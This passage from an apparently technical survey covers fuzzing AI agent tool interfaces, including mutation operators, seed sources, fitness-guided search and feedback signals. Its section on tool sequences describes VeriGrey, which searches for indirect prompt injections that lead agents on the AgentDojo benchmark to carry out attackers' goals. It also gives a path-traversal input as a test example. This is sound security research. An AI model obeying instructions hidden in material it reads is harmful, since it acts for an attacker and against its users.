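The fuzzer also has to recompute whatever depends on the changed content. For an MCP call over HTTP, that includes headers that must match the body. For other formats, it can include compression or checksums. *Protocol Prying* (2026) describes a fuzzer for Apple's AirDrop file sharing that mutates a file archive before compressing it, so the compressed data stay intact. This raised the acceptance rate to over 90%. *SeriCrypt* (2026) tested six cryptographic protocols and found that most blind byte changes failed the server's cryptographic checks. On all six, a fuzzer that changed fields and then rebuilt the message covered more code in four hours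 than two established protocol fuzzers.

### The main operators

Each row below starts from the same accepted booking.

| Operator | Example | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary value | `note` with 100 characters, then 101 | Accepted, then refused |
| Type change | `room` as the number 204 | Refused |
| Omitted field | No `note` | Refused |
| Extra field | `"colour": "red"` added | Accepted, since the schema allows extra arguments |
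| Nested value | `note` as a list inside a list, 1,000 levels deep | Refused, if the parser copes with the depth |
| Oversized value | `note` with ten million characters | Refused |
| Value copied from another call | `room` taken from the reply of a room-listing tool | Accepted |
| Relation kept | Both dates moved a year later | Accepted |
| Relation broken | `end` moved to 2 November | Refused |

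Copied values matter most for identifiers that no generator could guess, such as a shopping tool's `basket_id`. *RESTler* (Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk, 2019) automated this copying for cloud services. If one request returns a resource identifier that another needs, the fuzzer sends the first request and inserts the identifier from its reply into the second.

A fuzzer can sometimes discover an unknown relation between fields by experiment. *HOPPER* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) did this for C libraries, where a function often takes an array and a separate number that has to match its length. When a call reads past the end of an array of length N, HOPPER sets each numerical argument in turn to N − 1, N and N + 1. If only N + 1 causes the crash, HOPPER records that the argument should equal the array's length and corrects later mutants to match. Most agent tools return an error instead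 of crashing this way, but the same three trials work if the fuzzer checks for rejections instead.

The best evidence on the structural operators comes from REST APIs, the web interfaces that programs use to call cloud services. Like agent tools, they take JSON described by a schema. In *Intelligent REST API Data Fuzzing*, Godefroid, Huang and Polishchuk (2020) tested four operators on Microsoft's Azure DNS service, applying each to one node of the JSON tree, several nodes along one path, or any set of nodes. They tried at most 1,000 altered schemas per request type. They could not measure code coverage on a remote service, so they counted distinct error types, each defined by an error code and a message.

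| Operator | One node | Nodes on one path | Any set of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a child | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Keep only one child | 11 | 19 | 12 |
| Change a type | 61 | 61 | 18 |
| Duplicate a child | 47 | 40 | 16 |

Changing many types at once found less than a third as many errors as changing one. A type error often stops the parser immediately, so the other changes in the same call have no effect. JSON has six basic types and `book_room` has four fields, so there are 4 × 5 = 20 ways to change the type of one field and 6⁴ − 1 = 1,295 ways to change the types of one or more. If the validator stops at the first error, almost all of the 1,275 calls that change two or more types get a reply the tester has already seen.

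Counting error types shows how many different ways a service rejects requests, but little about the code behind the checks. But Godefroid and colleagues went on to test several Azure services with the best combination of operators, search order and data values, and found hundreds of internal server errors. They traced these to 17 distinct bugs, all of which Azure's developers confirmed.

### How many fields to change at once

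Suppose each mutated field stays valid with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If the fuzzer mutates k fields, the whole call stays valid with probability 0.3^k.

| Fields changed | Share of calls accepted | Average calls per accepted call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 9% | 11 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 37 |
| 4 | 0.81% | 123 |

This favours changing one field at a time, but some faults appear only when two fields have unusual values together. The fuzzer can reach such combinations in fewer calls by using accepted mutants as new seeds. If it changes one field until the tool accepts the result, then moves on to the next, it needs an average of 4 × 3.3 ≈ 13 calls to change all four fields, compared with 123 if it changes them all at once.

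The independence assumption fails for related fields. If the fuzzer moves `start` by a random whole number of days, up to 30 in either direction, the tool accepts only 31 of the 60 possible results, because the other 29 put `start` on or after `end`. If it moves both dates by the same amount, the tool accepts every result. A fuzzer that moves the dates together can therefore send bookings that cross New Year or include 29 February, where date code often fails, without the order check rejecting any of them.

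Mutation can also be too cautious, because a mutant almost identical to its seed will probably run the same code. Byte-level fuzzers control how much they change with the mutation ratio, the number of flipped bits divided by the number of bits in the seed. Manès and colleagues report that earlier work on the fuzzer SymFuzz found that results were sensitive to this ratio and that no single value suited every program. Some fuzzers try several ratios and give more time to those that work. A tool tester could do the same with the number of changed fields, and use a search score to decide which mutants to keep.

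### Calls that ought to fail

Sometimes the tester wants to confirm that a tool correctly refuses a call. This is the right test when a rule protects something, such as the files outside a workspace or the consistency of a calendar. It also makes sense for any tool that a language model calls, because the model will sometimes omit a field or invent one.

The mutant should break one rule and satisfy all the others. If a call has both a malformed room and an `end` before its `start`, a refusal may come from the room check, so it doesn't show whether the tool checks the dates. *SemFuzz* (2026), a fuzzer for network protocols, works this way. A language model turns each protocol rule into a deliberate violation, and the fuzzer applies it to a real message by adding, removing or updating fields. *EVSEFuzz* (2026), which tests the protocols of electric-vehicle charging stations, is less targeted.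 It builds messages of one to seven fields with random values, and these messages lack required fields, contain unsupported ones, or repeat a field with different values.

Repeated fields are worth testing separately. If a call contains two `end` fields, one program may read the first and another the last, so a gateway could check one date while the tool books the other. Many JSON libraries store an object as a dictionary with one value per name, so a mutator built on such a library has to edit the JSON text directly to repeat a field.

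A server that correctly rejects an `end` before `start` replies promptly with `isError` set to true and text that names the fields and the rule, so that a model can correct the call. The calendar is unchanged, and the next valid booking succeeds. On a REST service, Godefroid and colleagues could rely on HTTP status codes to distinguish invalid requests that the service handled (4xx) from failures it didn't handle (5xx). MCP's `isError` flag doesn't make this distinction. "end must be later than start" and a raw Python exception such as "KeyError: 'end'" can arrive in identical wrappers, so the tester has to read the text.

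### Where seeds come from

A fuzzer tends to generate inputs similar to its seeds, whichever mutation operators it uses, so the choice of seeds largely determines what it will find.

Examples in documentation are easy to collect, and Godefroid and colleagues extract values from them automatically. However, these examples usually show the simplest use of a tool, and they can be abbreviated or out of date. The sample MCP call, for instance, omits its `_meta` entries.

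Recorded calls are useful seeds because the tool accepted them at least once. But they over-represent common uses, so an optional argument that nobody uses will be missing from the seeds. They may also contain private data or expired identifiers.

Data generators produce realistic names, dates or addresses in any quantity and can cover rare values evenly. They follow only the rules their programmer knew, so their output may break every hidden constraint.

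Language models can infer from a name like `start` and the word "Reserve" that a tool probably takes a date. Ananto and colleagues have a model write seeds from each tool's description and arguments. The model also adapts known attack strings from a curated set, and it can call eight helper programs that build valid PDFs, ZIP archives and other files. These seeds tend to be typical values and familiar attacks, so an unusual rule specific to one company's tool may go untested.

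A mixture of sources is probably the safest choice, since a gap in one is often covered by another.

### Property-based testing

A tester who already knows the constraints can write them into a generator. In property-based testing, the tester states a property that should hold for every input of some kind, and a library generates inputs in search of a counterexample. Here is such a test for `book_room`, written for the Python library Hypothesis:

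```python
@given(room=from_regex(r"[A-C]-[0-9]{3}", fullmatch=True),
       start=dates(max_value=date(2099, 12, 31)),
       days=integers(min_value=1, max_value=30),
       note=text(max_size=100))
def test_valid_booking_is_accepted(room, start, days, note):
    reset_calendar()
    end = start + timedelta(days=days)
    reply = book_room(room, str(start), str(end), note)
    assert reply["isError"] is False
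```

The lines under `@given` describe the inputs, and the last line checks that the tool accepts every valid booking on an empty calendar. The test generates a start date and a positive number of days, then adds them to get `end`, so the dates are always in the right order. A companion test could break one rule and assert that the tool refuses the call and leaves the calendar unchanged.

MCP Server Fuzzer, an open-source command-line program, applies Hypothesis and its own generators to MCP servers. It requests a server's list of tools and generates arguments from their schemas. Its *Fuzzer Design* describes two phases. The realistic phase sends only values that satisfy the schema, cycling through the minimum, middle and maximum of each range and through every permitted value. The aggressive phase sends attack strings, values just outside a limit, and values of the wrong type. The program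 doesn't measure coverage, so it also works on remote servers. It summarises each reply by features such as the error type and the shape of the response, and saves an input as a seed if it produces a new summary.

According to the documentation, this approach may miss paths specific to one implementation. `book_room` would be a hard case because its schema accepts any four strings, so the realistic phase would have almost nothing to guide it.

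The developer's own results, in MCP Server Fuzzer's *MCP Server Fuzz Results & Fuzzer Testing Guide*, cover three servers:

| Server | Tools tested | Runs | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome DevTools MCP | 26 | 130 | 13 |
| DesktopCommanderMCP | 23 | 115 | 4 |
| MCP Server Chart | 14 | 50 | 49 |

These figures show how often a server returned an error, which is a poor measure of how many faults it has. For Chrome DevTools, the guide reports seven "vulnerabilities", one for each tool that raised an exception. The examples it gives are correct refusals, such as rejecting "unknown_value" as a screenshot format, and the same page describes the server's validation as excellent. Most of the errors listed for the chart server are also refusals of wrong types, missing fields or empty data. A few might be real faults, including tools that ran for more than 60 seconds and rendering errors on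 malformed input.

The guide's totals are also inconsistent. Its summary claims more than 650 runs and an average success rate above 90%, but its tables contain 295 runs with 66 exceptions, a success rate of 78%. The near-total failure on the chart server still shows that arguments built from a schema reached very little of the code that draws charts.

### Language models as mutators

A language model can also mutate inputs itself. In *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) connected open models to AFL++, a widely used coverage-guided fuzzer. The fuzzer sent the model an input as hexadecimal text, and the model analysed it and returned a changed version. The prompt contained zero, one or three examples of earlier mutations. They tested Llama 3.3 on 25 standard fuzzing targets and three other models on six of those targets, in runs of one and four hours.

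The team concludes that more examples can improve syntax but reduce diversity. The evidence for reduced diversity is stronger than the evidence for improved syntax, although it varies by target and running time. With three examples, the model repeated itself more often overall, and higher repetition went with lower code coverage. Some of the repetition may have occurred because the team fixed the model's randomness setting at zero, which makes it tend to give the same answer to the same prompt.

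The claim about syntax is weaker. The team's plots show the rate of correct syntax falling slightly on most targets as the number of examples rises, though the rates also become more consistent. A reply counts as "correct" if it contains usable hexadecimal text in the required place, whether or not the target accepts the input.

No model beat plain AFL++ consistently. In four-hour runs with three examples, Llama 3.3 covered 40.3% of branches in a font library, compared with 38.7% for AFL++, but only 26.9% in the SQLite database, compared with 63.3%. The 26.9% figure was the same for every number of examples and both running times, which suggests that something other than mutation quality was limiting the fuzzer. About 35% of queries to the model timed out, while AFL++ alone can run more than 3,000 inputs a second. Newer models would presumably do better, especially on JSON, which is easier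 for them to read than hexadecimal, but they would still be slower than AFL++.

Maltsis and Winterer (2026), in *Typed Template Fuzzing*, avoid the delay by using the model only once per seed. It labels each expression in a sample program with its type and the variables available at that point. A simple procedure compares the labelled text with the original, character by character, and repairs any copying mistakes. After that, the fuzzer works without the model, replacing one expression with another of the same type. Take these two lines of TypeScript:

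```typescript
let x = 3;
let y = x * 2;
```

The fuzzer can replace the 3 with `2 * 3`, using the multiplication from the second line, but not with `x`, because `x` doesn't exist yet.

On average, 96% of the mutants were valid across 21 input languages, and Maltsis and Winterer reported 135 bugs in six months, 128 of them new. They tested compilers, interpreters, databases and libraries, so the result doesn't carry over directly to tool calls. It is most relevant to arguments that contain code or database queries. The same idea would suit a call with many fields, where a model would label the fields once and a fast program would then generate the mutants.

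### Reducing a failing call

A call that triggers a fault usually contains a lot that is irrelevant to the fault. Test-case reduction removes the irrelevant parts while checking that the failure remains. Fuzzers use "minimization" for two different operations, both useful for tool calls. Manès and colleagues note that AFL's "test case minimization" makes an input smaller, while "crash minimization" in BFF, another fuzzer, minimizes the number of bits that differ from the input's seed.

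Suppose `book_room` answers this call with "database error: unterminated string":

```json
{
  "room": "C-117",
  "start": "2027-02-01",
  "end": "2027-03-15",
  "note": "Don't move desks",
  "colour": [[[]]]
}
```

The reducer resets the calendar before each trial so that an earlier booking can't interfere, and it keeps a change only if the same database error occurs again.

1. It removes `colour`. The error returns, so the field stays out.
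2. It tries removing each of the other four fields. The tool replies that a required field is missing, which is a different error, so the reducer puts each field back.
3. It restores the seed's room, B-204, and then both of the seed's dates together. The error returns both times. Restoring `end` alone would have put it before `start` and caused an ordinary refusal.
4. It tries the first half of the note, "Don't mo", and then the first half of that, "Don'". Both still fail. The tool accepts "Do", so the reducer tries the other half, "n'", which fails. It accepts "n", but a single apostrophe fails. It also accepts an empty note.

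After 14 trials, this is left:

```json
{"room":"B-204","start":"2026-11-03","end":"2026-11-05","note":"'"}
```

Requiring the same error matters because a reducer that accepted any result with `isError` set to true would have removed all the fields and returned an empty call as the smallest failure.

Halving can stop too early when a fault needs two characters that are far apart, because neither half triggers it alone. Delta debugging, the standard method, then tries removing smaller pieces. Hypothesis reduces counterexamples automatically. HOPPER also trims inputs that reach new code without failing, which leaves fewer irrelevant parts for later mutations to change.

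The reduced booking differs from a working one only in its note, which is a single apostrophe. A developer would know to check how the tool uses the note. The tool is probably pasting it straight into a database command, where an apostrophe marks the end of a string.

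## Guiding the search with fitness, coverage and other feedback

A fuzzer that keeps only accepted calls discards useful information about the rejected ones. If `book_room` rejects a 140-character note and a 101-character note, the second is nearly short enough, so it is the better one to mutate next. Search-based testing expresses this closeness as a number, called fitness, and uses it to choose which calls to mutate. Other fuzzers keep any input that makes the target do something new, without aiming at a particular result.

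### The evolutionary loop

Many search-based testers use an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of inputs over a series of rounds, or generations. In outline:

```text
population ← N starting calls
archive ← empty
repeat until the budget runs out:
    for each new call in population:
        run it and compute its fitness
        if it reached a goal, copy it to archive
    parents ← the calls with the best fitness
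    children ← empty
    until parents and children together number N:
        child ← crossover(one parent, another parent)
        child ← mutate(child)
        add child to children
    population ← parents and children
return archive
```

Crossover builds a child from parts of two parents, such as the dates of one booking and the note of another. Mutation then changes the child with an operator like those in the previous section. The archive stores every call that reached a goal, so these calls aren't lost in later generations.

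A goal can be anything the tester can check automatically, such as getting a call accepted or making the tool run a particular line of code. Large programs have thousands of possible goals. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2025) describes how EvoMaster, an open-source fuzzer for web APIs, keeps a separate population for each goal, archives the first test that reaches it, and then stops working on it. EvoMaster's default algorithm uses mutation but not crossover.

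### Measuring how close a call came

The usual measure of closeness is branch distance, which Bogdan Korel introduced in the 1990s. It states how far a condition in the code was from having the desired result. If the program tests whether x equals 42, the distance is |x − 42|, so 50 is at distance 8 and 43 is at distance 1. For the rule that `end` must be later than `start`, the distance is 0 if the rule holds and otherwise

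start − end + 1, in days.

A booking that ends on the day it starts is therefore at distance 1, because moving `end` by one day would fix it.

A call may have to pass several checks, so its fitness also has to reflect how many it has passed. Suppose `book_room` checks the form of the room, the form of the dates, the order of the dates and the length of the note, in that order, and stops at the first failure. Let c be the number of checks a call passed and d its distance on the check that stopped it. Then

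F = (3 − c) + d / (d + 1).

A lower score is better, and an accepted call scores 0. The first term counts the checks remaining after the one that failed. The second is the distance, normalised (scaled to the range from 0 to 1).

Without normalisation, a call that failed only the last check because its note was 40 characters too long would score 40. A call that failed the previous check by one day would score 2, although it had made less progress. Arcuri, in *It Really Does Matter How You Normalise the Branch Distance*, explains that testers normalise the distance because the number of remaining steps matters more. *Automated Test Generation for Scratch Programs* (2022) uses the formula d / (d + 1) for the same reason.

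*SHIFT* (2026) instead uses 1 − 1.001^(−d), which also rises from 0 towards 1. Both formulas put distances in the same order, so a search that only ranks calls can use either, unless rounding gives different distances the same score. In double-precision arithmetic, SHIFT's formula gives exactly 1 for every distance above about 37,000. If a tester measured dates in seconds, a booking that ended a day too early would score the same as one that ended a year too early. The first formula has this problem only at distances around 10¹⁶.

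### Two generations of bookings

Take a population of four bookings, from which the search keeps the best two as parents and adds two children.

| Call | Relevant content | First failed check | Distance | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 to 5 November; note of 140 characters | Note length | 40 | 40/41 = 0.976 |
| B | 10 to 4 November; note of 15 characters | Date order | 7 | 1 + 7/8 = 1.875 |
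| C | 8 to 8 November; note of 220 characters | Date order | 1 | 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 |
| D | Room Z-204 | Room form | 23 | 3 + 23/24 = 3.958 |

The distance for D is the number of letters from Z back to C, the nearest permitted letter. A and C have the best scores, so they become the parents.

| Generation | Child | How the search made it | Note length | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | Room from C, the rest from A; deleted 22 characters of the note | 118 | 18/19 = 0.947 |
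| 1 | F | Dates from A, the rest from C; changed one letter of the note | 220 | 120/121 = 0.992 |
| 2 | G | Room from A, the rest from E; deleted 9 characters | 109 | 9/10 = 0.900 |
| 2 | H | Dates from A, the rest from E; deleted 25 characters | 93 | 0 |

After the first generation, E and A have the best scores and become the next parents. One of their children, H, is an accepted booking, and the search archives it.

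The search could have finished a generation earlier by combining A's dates with B's short note, which would have produced an accepted booking. But `book_room` rejected B's dates before checking its note, so the short note didn't improve B's score and the search discarded B.

### What the tester must know, and where the slope disappears

Each distance in the example relies on knowledge that isn't in the input schema.

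| Check | Distance | What the tester must know |
|---|---|---|
| Form of `room` | How far each character is from a permitted one | The pattern |
| Form of the dates | Number of characters to change | The date format |
| Order of the dates | start − end + 1 | That the tool compares these two fields |
| Length of `note` | Length − 100 | The limit |

The tester also needs to know which check failed, and an error message may reveal this. Sometimes the message also gives enough detail to compute how far the input is from passing. The tester can compute this distance from "Note has 140 characters; the maximum is 100", but not from "note: too long".

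A tester who already knew all four rules would hardly need a search, since a property-based generator could produce valid bookings directly. Search is more useful when software can measure the distances automatically. EvoMaster modifies a compiled Java or Kotlin program to record the values in every comparison, so it could record that 140 was compared with 100 without being given the rule. Sahin and colleagues note that EvoMaster's support for JavaScript, TypeScript and C# is no longer maintained, so a tester with an MCP server in TypeScript would need another way to collect these measurements.

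If a check reports only success or failure, the best available distance is 0 or 1. Here is how the fitness of the note changes:

| Note length | Fitness with the true distance | Fitness with yes or no only |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0.976 | 0.5 |
| 118 | 0.947 | 0.5 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Every note over the limit now has the same score, so selection doesn't favor 101 characters over 140. Researchers call such a flat region a plateau. This one isn't serious, because random deletions will soon make the note short enough, and the earlier doubling and halving method works with only yes-or-no answers. A room name is much harder to find, because if every wrong name gets the same reply, the search is no better than blind guessing.

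Plateaus are common in real services. Sahin and colleagues used EvoMaster to run random walks of 1,000 steps on 23 web APIs, changing the test at each step and recording its fitness for 7,029 branches. On average, the longest stretch without a change in fitness took up 82% of a walk. Otherwise, fitness changed smoothly, with few false peaks where a search might get stuck. Plateaus may be a bigger problem than these figures suggest, because the analysis left out 2,008 branches that the tests reached but never took in the desired direction.

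Code can create a plateau even when the comparison is numerical. Suppose the tool computes `too_long = len(note) > 100` and tests `if too_long` many lines later. By then, only true or false remains, so the distance from 100 is lost. A testability transformation rewrites a copy of the program to keep that distance available at the decision. Someone testing a remote tool can't do this, but errors that name the offending field still help. With them, the fitness can improve each time a call gets past another check, instead of staying flat until the call passes them all.

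### Satisfying a grammar and constraints together

Because a grammar has no convenient way to express a rule like the order of the two dates, FANDANGO, a test generator from the CISPA research centre in Germany, combines a grammar with constraints in Python. For `book_room`, the tester might write something like this, in simplified notation:

```text
<call>   ::= <room> <start> <end> <note>
<room>   ::= <letter> "-" <digit> <digit> <digit>
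<letter> ::= "A" | "B" | "C"
<start>  ::= <date>
<end>    ::= <date>

where date(<end>) > date(<start>)
where len(<note>) <= 100
```

The full version would also define dates, digits and notes. FANDANGO generates a population of random bookings from the grammar, so every room has a valid form from the start. It then scores each booking by how well it satisfies the constraints and breeds new bookings from the best ones. Mutation replaces one part of a booking with a newly generated part of the same kind, and crossover swaps matching parts between two bookings. Liggesmeyer, Zamudio Amaya and Zeller (2025), who extend FANDANGO to network protocols in *Language-Based Protocol Testing*, point out that these operations can't break the grammar. The search can therefore concentrate on the constraints.

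In this approach the solver runs the whole search on the tester's computer and sends only finished inputs to the tool. It evaluates every constraint on every candidate, without stopping at the first failure. This changes which of the four bookings above survive as parents. If the solver adds up the normalised distances, B scores 7/8 = 0.875 for its dates and 0 for its note, which makes it slightly better than A. The solver keeps both, and crossing them can produce an accepted booking in the first generation.

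The main alternative to evolutionary search is a symbolic solver, which treats the constraints as logical formulas and tries to derive an input that satisfies them. *FANDANGO* (Amaya Zamudio, Smytzek and Zeller, 2025) reports that its evolutionary search was 10 to 1,000 times faster than ISLa, the leading symbolic tool. It also lets testers use any Python function in their constraints instead of the small language a symbolic solver supports.

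Adding up the scores has drawbacks, though. Crump, Turcotte and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs*, gave FANDANGO a grammar for tables and the constraint that all rows have the same number of fields. It produced only tables with one row or one column, which satisfy the constraint trivially. When they asked for exactly three rows and three columns, FANDANGO took more than ten seconds to find a single valid table. A tester of `book_room` might similarly get many very short notes and have to add a constraint requiring long ones.

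Crump and colleagues rewrote the system in Rust and added a second search method that treats each constraint as a separate objective. One candidate beats another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The search can therefore keep candidates with different strengths, and satisfying an easy constraint doesn't make up for failing a hard one.

They tested both methods on programs in a subset of C, giving each a minute for generation and compilation together. When the methods only had to follow the rules for valid programs, the compiler accepted all 2,145 programs from the summed score and 2,142 of 2,143 from the separate objectives. When they added goals for the kind of program to generate, none of the 584 programs from the summed score were valid, compared with 877 of 939 from the separate objectives. So the summed score, which is simpler, is probably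 good enough for a tool like `book_room`, which has few constraints and no conflicts between them.

Someone still has to supply the rules. *Search-Based Generation of Complex Inputs with FANDANGO* (2026) describes them as "fully specified Python constraints" and reports that all generated inputs are valid. That result only covers rules the tester has written down. If the tester doesn't know that notes are limited to 100 characters, FANDANGO will generate longer ones and the tool will reject them. Crump and colleagues ran every program through a real compiler because they knew their list of rules was incomplete. For an undocumented tool, the tester would first have to learn the rules from its rejections, code or prose description, then correct them whenever the tool rejects a call they allow.

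### Rewarding new behaviour

Distance to acceptance stops being useful as a score once calls are being accepted, because every accepted call has a distance of 0. The tester then wants variety, and different fuzzers use different signals to detect it.

| Signal | Access needed | How the fuzzer uses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | A copy of the tool that records which code runs | Keeps inputs that run new code | Different behaviour can run the same code |
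| Response novelty | The replies | Keeps inputs that get a new kind of reply | A new identifier or wording can look like new behaviour |
| Tool sequence | A log of the agent's tool calls | Keeps inputs that lead to a new sequence | Misses events inside each tool |
| Planned mutations | The tester's own list of possible changes | Tries untested changes first | Misses anything outside the list |

Response novelty, which MCP Server Fuzzer uses, is often the only feedback available for a remote tool. It is important to reduce each reply to a few features, as that program does. If each `book_room` confirmation contained a new booking number, a fuzzer that compared the full text would save every accepted call as a new discovery.

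Code coverage is the standard signal for programs that testers can run locally, but it isn't always the most efficient. *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) examined database testing in which the fuzzer runs two related queries and checks that their results agree. A signal based on differences in the code that the two queries executed improved bug-finding efficiency by 41% over ordinary code coverage. A database-specific signal, based on whether a query made the database choose a new plan for fetching data, often did better still. This suggests looking for a signal that suits the target, and for an AI agent the sequence of tool calls is an obvious candidate.

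### Sequences of tools

In *VeriGrey*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that branch coverage represents an agent's behaviour poorly. In a conventional program, a new branch usually corresponds to a new kind of behaviour. In an agent, the language model makes most of the decisions, and the surrounding code may follow the same path whichever tool the model chooses. For example, the same lines might handle both reading a file and overwriting it.

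VeriGrey records the sequence of tools an agent invokes, with their arguments. A test input that produces a new sequence becomes a seed for later mutations. The fuzzer gives a seed one extra mutation if it led to a tool that no earlier test had used, another if it led to a new transition from one tool to the next, and another if the whole sequence was new. Distinguishing sequences too finely, such as by counting a read of a different file as a new sequence, could fill the pool with similar seeds.

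Zhang and colleagues used this feedback to search for indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. They tested the search on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. Each user task had its own campaign of up to 100 agent runs. The score was the share of the attacker's goals that the agent carried out at least once during the campaign.

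With GPT-4.1 as the agent's model, VeriGrey scored 70.7% and a black-box baseline scored 37.7%. The paper's "33% additional efficacy" is the difference in percentage points, and VeriGrey's score was 88% higher in relative terms. The gain was 10.6 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14.1 with Qwen3 235B. All three models date from 2025, and the results may differ with newer ones.

Only part of the gain comes from the feedback. The team built the baseline themselves because the code for an existing black-box tool, AgentVigil, wasn't public. Their baseline lacked both the tool-sequence feedback and VeriGrey's method of mutating inputs. An ablation, in which the team removed one component at a time, separates the two:

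| Version, with GPT-4.1 | Easy goals | Medium goals | Hard goals | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VeriGrey | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 70.7% |
| Without feedback | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% | 59.6% |

Removing the feedback lowered the overall score by 11.1 points. Removing the mutation method lowered it by more than twice as much, to 44.0%. But feedback was especially valuable for hard goals, where removing it halved the success rate. Zhang and colleagues explain that hard goals usually take more steps, and that the feedback favours inputs that lead to long sequences of tool calls.

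The ablation shows that using tool sequences as feedback is better than using no feedback, at least on this benchmark. It doesn't compare tool sequences with branch coverage, so the case against branch coverage still depends on the argument about how agents work. That argument applies only to the agent. Branch coverage may still work well for testing the code of `book_room`, where a new branch might handle bookings across New Year.

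### Counting planned mutations

An agent with persistent memory keeps records from earlier conversations and retrieves them when they seem relevant. It may fail to find a correct record after a small change in the user's wording, or choose an outdated one instead. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces U-Fuzz, which searches for such failures. It changes the question or the memory, but not both at once, so a difference in behaviour has only one possible cause.

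A user can phrase a question in endless ways, so U-Fuzz can't measure what share of all possible questions it has tried. Instead it lists the changes available from its current seeds. Each item on the list, which Meng and colleagues call a mutation obligation, combines a seed, an operator and the specific thing to change. Mutation coverage is then

obligations tested with at least one valid mutant / all obligations on the list.

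Suppose an agent has stored the favourite rooms of three teams, and the seed asks which room the budget team prefers. With one operator of each type, the list could contain the following:

- rephrase the question (1 obligation);
- ask about either of the other teams (2);
- ask about a team that isn't in memory (1);
- update the budget team's room (1);
- delete the budget team's room (1);
- change the record of either other team, which shouldn't affect the answer (2).

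If U-Fuzz has run valid tests for six of these eight obligations, mutation coverage is 75%. U-Fuzz works on the untested obligations before generating more variations of the tested ones, and gives up on an obligation only after a fixed number of failed attempts to write a valid mutant. Interesting mutants become seeds for the next round and add new obligations, so full coverage in one round doesn't mean that the search is complete. The list also leaves out any change that the designers didn't think of.

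U-Fuzz uses three further signals to decide which mutants to keep or try first: memory records that no test has retrieved before, new combinations of retrieved records, and large changes in the records' ranking after a harmless rephrasing. It doesn't use which tests failed as a signal, so the search can't simply collect variations of a failure it has already found.

Meng and colleagues compared U-Fuzz with random mutation and with a search that rewarded only newly retrieved records. The figures below are averages over three runs of 8,000 tests each on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. Each cell gives the number of distinct failures, followed by the share of memory records that the tests retrieved at least once.

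| Memory system | Random mutation | Record coverage only | U-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 12.7; 40% | 27.7; 59% | 45.3; 62% |
| A-Mem | 21.7; 24% | 31.3; 54% | 73.3; 55% |
| Graphiti | 18.7; 27% | 30.3; 47% | 62.0; 46% |
| MemOS | 15.0; 34% | 30.0; 65% | 53.7; 67% |

The last two methods retrieved nearly the same share of records, but U-Fuzz found 1.6 to 2.3 times as many failures. Retrieving a record once is evidently a weak test of whether the agent uses it reliably. Code coverage has the same limitation, because a line of `book_room` that runs correctly for one booking may fail for another.

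The team also tested U-Fuzz on agents that hid which records they had retrieved, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the models. The fuzzer could measure novelty only from the final response, but it still found more failures than random mutation or a language model choosing its own mutations. This is encouraging for black-box testing, but it doesn't show how much response novelty contributed, because U-Fuzz still used its list of obligations.

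### Whether guidance beats random generation

There seems to be no controlled comparison of guided search and random generation on agent tool interfaces. The closest evidence comes from a study of web APIs by Sahin and colleagues. EvoMaster's guided search covered 47.4% of lines on average, compared with 31.2% for the random walk, and did better on 22 of the 23 APIs. It also found an average of 46.4 faults, compared with 17.7 for the random walk.

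Sahin and colleagues warn that this wasn't a fair comparison of the algorithms. Both methods ran 1,000 tests, but each test could contain one to ten calls. The random walk made more calls, an average of 4,741 compared with 2,980, so the imbalance probably didn't help the guided search. A more important problem is that a random walk keeps changing the same test, whether or not the last change improved it. Generating new calls from the schema each time might have worked better.

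The advantage of coverage guidance can disappear when the random inputs are already good. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026) tested input generators that AI agents had written for conventional programs, both with and without coverage guidance. Guidance didn't significantly improve branch coverage on any benchmark, and the average differences for three versions of the system were −0.1%, +0.8% and +2.0%. The likely reason is that the generators already contained most of the knowledge about valid inputs that guidance would otherwise have provided.

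*NecoFuzz* (2025) reports a similar result for software that runs virtual machines inside other virtual machines. The fuzzer adjusted each input to a nearly valid state and then introduced a few invalid values. Coverage guidance helped less than expected, because the adjustment often made slightly different inputs identical. Trying a wide range of nearly valid states covered more code than making small changes to promising inputs.

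As in these cases, a tester who knows the rules of an agent tool like `book_room` can write a short generator that produces any number of valid calls. Guidance is then more likely to help reach rare combinations deep in the tool's code than to help get calls accepted. A tester with a local server can check whether it helps by running the same generator with and without coverage feedback, allowing each version the same number of calls and resetting the calendar between runs.

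## Fuzzing tool code directly and recognising failures that do not crash

A good generator can produce calls that reach the code that carries out a tool's task, but the fuzzer still has to recognise when that code does something wrong. A crash check would miss a file tool that reads outside its permitted folder or a booking that ends before it starts. For example, an invented tool, `read_note`, is described as giving access to the notes in `/srv/notes`. Given the path `../../etc/passwd`, it returns the system's list of user accounts and sets `isError` to false.

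An error also does not always indicate a bug in the code being tested. *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested three Python frameworks for building agents. Two developers labelled each of 1,000 distinct failed tests, and only 28 exposed real bugs. In many such failures the test misuses the framework, and Python may raise the same kind of exception for a caller's mistake as for a fault in the library. Of the 40 new bugs the team later reported, 32 raised no unexpected exception.

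### Where a verdict gets its authority

In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) review 83 studies in which a language model writes a test oracle or acts as one. They recommend asking what a tester would cite to defend a verdict. A crash is easy to defend as a failure, since hardly anyone wants a program to crash. For `read_note`, the tester would have to cite the description, which specifies one folder. In other cases, the tester might cite a second implementation, an earlier version of the program, or criteria that a person supplied.

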